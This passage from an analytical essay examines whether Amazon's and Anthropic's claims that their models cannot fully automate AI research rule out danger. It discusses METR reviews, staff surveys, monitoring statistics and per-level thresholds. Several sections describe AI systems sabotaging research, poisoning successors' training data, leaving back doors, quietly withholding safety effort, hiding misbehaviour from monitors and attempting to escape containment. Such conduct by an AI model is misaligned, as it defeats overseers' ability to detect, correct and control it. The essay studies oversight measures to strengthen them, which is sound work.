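| Researchers' time | Use software to record how long they spend on research and on checking AI's work | OpenAI's ratio of agents' work to people's, which doesn't show time spent checking |
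| Defects in AI's work | Take random samples and compare defect rates under different levels of review | He and colleagues' figures, from a company outside frontier AI |
| Subversion incidents | Count attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour, and grade their severity | OpenAI's summaries of some incidents |
| Detection of planted sabotage | Tell a model to sabotage a realistic copy of the research process, and count how often the company's checks catch it | OpenAI's account of having its models try to break out of containment, which tests a different safeguard |

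The published record of incidents is incomplete. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing them, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). He said OpenAI was prioritising incidents by severity and would continue to publish summaries. The record can't show how often attempts occur. The number of published incidents could rise because models misbehave more or because monitoring improves, and it could fall because models get better at hiding misbehaviour.

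Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI took a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work became more common, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They acknowledge that some of the metrics could expose a company's strategy or weaknesses, and suggest that governments confidentially collect those on decisions and incidents. Ball supports similar outside checks, with evaluators working inside the largest companies and a duty to make worrying incidents public.

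The test with planted sabotage would check Ball's condition most directly, because it would measure whether people and their tools notice a harmful change. Its result would depend on how realistic the copy was and whether the model sabotaged the work as skilfully as it could.

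## What a claim that rules out only full automation leaves open

Amazon and Anthropic have each published safety arguments that the danger from AI research is low because their models can't fully automate it. This is a simpler claim than that people would notice planted sabotage. Outside reviewers accepted the conclusion for the models in question, but the same argument would also apply to much more capable models that still can't fully automate the research.

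### Amazon's Nova models

Amazon's threshold is AI that can fully replace people, from research to deployment, in making frontier models "that will pose severe risk", for example by speeding up work on biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model that could do all the research but needed people to handle deployment would fall below this threshold.

Krishna and colleagues tested Nova Premier on RE-Bench and in simulations where several copies of the model worked together or competed on a research goal. In one RE-Bench task, Nova Premier had to repair a language model with a corrupted table of word representations. It worked out the model's true size from error messages and built a replacement, but submitted it without checking that it would load, and the scoring program crashed. In the simulations, automated judges flagged 56% of scenarios, compared with 33% for the weaker Nova Pro. METR agreed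 that Nova Premier was below the threshold and thought that better prompts or modest further training were unlikely to change that.

Amazon applied the same threshold to a later model, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures. On the repair task, the model copied healthy word representations from a smaller model without checking that they were the right shape. Asked to build and train a language model from a restricted set of operations, it tried one design after another and overlooked the training. It did find a valid way to speed up a fine-tuning script, but only by trial and error. METR judged this model, too, to be below the threshold, relying mainly on transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied.

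Amazon's conclusion is well supported, because a model that forgets to train a network is far from able to run a laboratory. The results would also have supported the stronger claim that neither model could do a junior researcher's work. But a model that outperformed most experts on RE-Bench, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, would also fall below Amazon's threshold if it still needed people for some part of the process. Someone who read only that a model was below the threshold couldn't tell whether it was like the models Amazon tested or like one that outperformed most experts on RE-Bench.

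### Anthropic's February 2026 argument

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk from automated research "very low". It describes the danger as AI that "rapidly accelerates progress in technical fields". Such acceleration could upset the balance of power within and between countries if people stayed in control, or lead to catastrophes started by AI systems if the AI had dangerous goals.

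Anthropic gave the low rating because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was "far from being able to fully automate" the work needed for research in key fields. But the danger was that research would accelerate, and Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. Its argument therefore also needed the premise that no lesser degree of automation would speed up research enough to be dangerous.

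In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the report's argument "misses the possibility of substantial AI R&D acceleration before its full automation". It gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still set the direction. METR thought this could still massively increase the rate of progress.

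METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. But it was "uncertain" whether that inability was enough to make the risk low.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence outside Anthropic's report, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR had done its own evaluation of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a scientific field. Anthropic had also privately shared benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR counted as meaningful evidence of lower risk.

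The lack of public reports is good evidence against full automation, which would be hard to hide once thousands of companies had the model. It is much weaker evidence against acceleration inside a laboratory, which outsiders can't see. METR itself later needed 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal records to measure that acceleration.

Anthropic expected AI to automate AI research before other dangerous fields such as weapons research, so it treated AI research as an early indicator. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with a comparison of AI's performance across fields. Without that argument, a model's inability to automate AI research is weak evidence of what it can do in chemistry.

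### The staff survey

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were too easy for Opus 4.6. For example, the consultancy SmarterX (2026) reports that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a test of writing faster chip code, where Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The question is sensible because a model that can't replace the most junior researcher can't replace the whole staff. But the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

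Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer, so Anthropic messaged them directly to ask for clarification. Anthropic reported that these five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one did not say. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

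The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" the company's next safety level for AI research. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Contacting only those who gave worrying answers could also have lowered the results, although METR saw summaries of the exchanges and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

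Even if all 15 respondents were honest and good at judging probabilities, their answers would be compatible with a high risk, since private estimates spread evenly between 0 and 50% would average 25%. More precise answers would solve that problem, but METR also doubts that staff can judge such things accurately, because developers in its 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

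SmarterX reports that the same 16 people estimated their productivity gains from the model at 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%. That average is a labour uplift of about 2.5. Under the square-root rule for labour, with software accounting for half of all progress, the laboratory's models would improve about 1.3 times as fast. Staff may have overestimated their gains, but their answers are consistent with each other, because a model can speed up every researcher without replacing any of them.

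### The August report

Anthropic published its second risk report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, says that the rating for automated research "stays at 'low'", but with less conviction than before because the best tests had saturated. However, the February rating was "very low", so the August report raised it a step, unless Anthropic had already changed it in the meantime.

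The August argument was better than February's because it also addressed the rate of progress. Anthropic said it had not reached its threshold of a doubled pace, but SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before. A claim about the pace of progress rules out the danger directly, so it doesn't need the doubtful premise about full automation.

METR's November review found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, and that the public version understated the acceleration. The wording that Rodriguez quotes, "by less than a factor of 2", described private figures that came to 1.97. Like the lowest answer in the staff survey, it gave an upper limit and left out the estimate. A laboratory at 1.97 times its old pace has no time left to prepare for a doubling, but the same wording would fit a laboratory at 1.1, which might have years.

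*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an external review of the company's risk report but had not done so. METR reviewed the report because Anthropic invited it to. Without that invitation, the public would have had only the figure "less than a factor of 2" to rely on.

### Acceleration without autonomy

METR's objection in the spring concerned a hypothetical case. By November, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while people still ran the research, so the gap in the February argument had become a practical problem.

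Partial automation can become extensive, as it has at OpenAI. Help Net Security reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of model output a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days that comes to more than $150,000, comparable to a salary. For the heaviest tenth of users, the daily figure was above $7,000. Agents still did little high-level planning, so a test for full automation would not detect any of this work.

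### Influence without acceleration

Krishna and colleagues describe Nova Premier as Amazon's "teacher for model distillation", meaning that developers train other models to imitate its outputs. It can therefore affect those models directly without doing any research, so its poor results on RE-Bench do not rule out harm by this route. There is no evidence that Nova Premier passed on anything harmful. But if a teacher model were misaligned, Amazon's threshold would not detect the problem, because it measures whether the model can replace researchers.

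Amazon cites covert sabotage as one reason for its threshold but has no lower threshold that would require a safeguard against it. Anthropic deals with sabotage separately, and its February report has about 45 pages on sabotage and five on automated research. The routes to catastrophe it covers include a model poisoning the training data of future models, leaving back doors in code for later misaligned models to use, and quietly withholding effort from safety research.

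Anthropic judged that such harm would be very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. It judged the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Neither condition includes the pace of research. The February report as a whole therefore has no gap, but its argument about automated research isn't enough on its own to show that a model is unable to shape its successors.

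### Too little time after the last safe reading

A developer's claim may be true when tested but out of date before anyone can act on it. The events of 2026 show how quickly this can happen.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross its entry-level researcher threshold |
| March | Anthropic's research staff were already using Mythos Preview, a stronger model |
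| 27 April | METR finished its review, which covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
| 15 July | The period covered by the August report ended, at about the time METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold |
| 14 August | Anthropic published the report, saying that it had not reached the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold |

The threshold was supposed to give early warning, but if METR is right about July, Anthropic met it 118 days before declaring that it had.

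How much margin a developer needs can be worked out roughly. Suppose an ability doubles every *d* months and the latest test puts it at a fraction *f* of the threshold. The time left is

*d* × log₂(1/*f*)

The warning time has to cover the wait until the next report, the delay in publishing it and the time needed to install safeguards. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and the August report was a month out of date when published. If safeguards take three months to install, the developer needs 7 to 10 months' warning. If ability doubles every four months, it must be below about 30% of the threshold to give 7 months' warning and below 18% to give 10. If the threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours, a measured horizon of 20 hours would be far too close, because it would leave only four months.

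Saturated tests make this worse, since a test can't show how close a model is to a higher threshold once the model has reached the maximum score. A long period of internal use also makes it worse. When METR assessed Nova 2.0 Lite, it asked Amazon for information that put an upper limit on the delay between internal use and release, because a model that has been used inside the company for months may already have affected the company's research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release one of its internal models, Model 2. A safety check tied to release might never cover such a model.

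### Whether a high threshold avoids false alarms

A developer might defend the high threshold by arguing that models would constantly cross a lower one. Nearly every frontier model can now assist with research engineering, and if that ability required a halt, either development would stop or staff would learn to ignore the threshold.

This is a good argument against attaching drastic measures to a low threshold. How sure a developer should be before acting depends on what the action costs. If a safeguard costs *c* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile when the probability of the danger is above *c*/*L*. A halt that cost 30% of the loss would be worthwhile only above a 30% probability, but extra logging that cost 1% would be worthwhile at just over 1%. A developer can therefore set several thresholds and reserve the expensive measures for the highest.

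Anthropic's old entry-level threshold required only a written case about misalignment, and in February the company published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks even though it said the model was below the threshold. So the company could manage the work of a false alarm, if it would have been one. The staff survey couldn't have helped anyone decide on a safeguard that takes so little work, because its lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50%.

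### Whether monitoring and alignment evidence cover the rest

Anthropic could reply that it never meant its claim about full automation to cover the lower levels, and that it relies on other evidence for those. METR's (2026) review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report lists four general claims that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic claims that a model trained by its usual methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous and consistent misaligned goals, and that tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of any. It also claims that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests, and that the model has only a limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to complete long software tasks.

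The structure of the reply's argument is sound, and the reply offers more than Amazon does. But an inability claim was attractive mainly because it held whatever the model's goals, and the reply loses that advantage because only two of the four claims are about what the model can't do. The other two are about its goals. The overall case also weakened during the year. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

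Business Today reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

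That is a serious system, and it does far more than Anthropic's staff could by reading everything. But the figures leave out whatever the monitors missed. If one decision in ten million were a deliberate attempt to tamper with a successor, there would be about 100 attempts in a month, and monitors that caught 95% would miss five of them. To make the case, a developer would have to show how often its monitors catch attempts planted as tests.

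It would also have to show that the safeguards are switched on, because a company can evidently believe for months that a safeguard is working everywhere when it isn't. The Next Web reports that for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations that contractors held with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. These filters are unrelated to research sabotage, but Anthropic listed them among its protections in February, during the lapse.

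### Whether partial automation is ordinary progress

Researchers have long used computers to build better computers, and no one asked for a safety case for compilers. A developer could argue that AI assistants continue this history and that only full automation would be new.

Better tools are part of ordinary progress when they keep it going at its usual pace, which is why Anthropic measures acceleration against a baseline. Doubling the pace breaks with that history. There is still a break on the sceptical reading of METR's data. Rodriguez cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks the public scores show a one-off jump from a larger training run and underlying progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. The comparison with older tools also fails for influence, because a compiler has no aims of its own, although it can pass on a fault or a back door that a person put there.

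The argument does point to a real difficulty, because developers have no agreed way to tell when ordinary tool use has become something more dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improving behaviour should trigger closer monitoring. It has started the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, with an initial grant of $875,000, to identify risk thresholds that people can act on. The project also aims to work out how developers should monitor systems that can modify their own behaviour, and whom they should alert.

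In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in a series on these thresholds, project lead Krystal Jackson (2026) asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The question about configurations is more promising. In terms of influence, a weak model that can edit training data without review is in a more dangerous configuration than a strong model that only answers questions, but a threshold based on research ability alone would rank the strong model as more dangerous. Separating routine development from "true" self-improvement could leave the same gaps as before if only a process without people counted as true.

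Thresholds based on configurations are harder to use in practice because configurations change easily. A developer can test a model once before using it, but an employee can give it access to a new dataset at any time. The developer would have to keep a record of what each model was allowed to change and check it continuously.

### Rewriting the claim level by level

The table replaces the claim "Our model cannot automate AI research, so it cannot cause a catastrophe by improving itself" with a separate denial for each level and one for influence, which can occur at any level. If a developer can't support a denial, the measures in the last column have to compensate for its absence.

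| Level | The developer denies that | Evidence for the denial | What must carry the case if the denial fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineering assistance | The model can write or run training, data or testing code that staff would use | It fails even easy engineering tasks after training on human demonstrations | Limits on access to training data and safety tests, and people who read every change to them |
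| Junior-researcher work | The model can finish more than 5% of week-long research tasks | People grade many long projects with vague briefs, without knowing whether a person or a model did the work | Checks during each project, complete logs, and a second team that repeats important results |
| Research direction | The model can choose questions and experiments about as well as staff | Its choices turn out clearly worse than theirs over months of trials | People who write the options as well as choosing between them, and who design the safety tests |
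| Full automation | AI systems can do every research task at an affordable cost | They repeatedly fail a named task that the research can't do without | Outside approval before the company hands over the remaining work |
| Rate multiplier | The laboratory will reach twice its old rate of progress before the next review | Records that include unreleased models, a forecast with its range, and an outside check of both | Longer gaps between model generations, and more staff and chips for safety and security |
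| Influence, at any level | The model can shape a successor for its own ends without anyone noticing | It fails when testers tell it to try, in a realistic copy of the laboratory | Monitoring with a known detection rate, evidence about the model's goals, and clean data from which to retrain |

For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon could have supported a claim that the model can't do a junior researcher's work, direct research or fully automate it. It could not have ruled out engineering assistance, because the model did speed up a script. Amazon would then have had to explain who reads the model's code and what the model is allowed to change. That is a modest requirement for a weak model, and the explanation would have been more informative than another statement that the model can't replace every researcher.

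For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have confidently ruled out only full automation. It had already admitted that ruling out entry-level research was becoming difficult. A more accurate February claim would have been that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, that it might be close to some junior work, and that the case against acceleration depended on Anthropic's records of its own pace. METR asked for evidence like those records, such as figures for algorithmic efficiency and for spending on different research inputs.

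Each denial also needs to state when it expires. Anthropic's staff were asked about one model's abilities over the next three months, assuming only modest improvements to the tools around it. Their answer therefore applied only until about May, and it never covered Mythos Preview, which the company's researchers were using by March.
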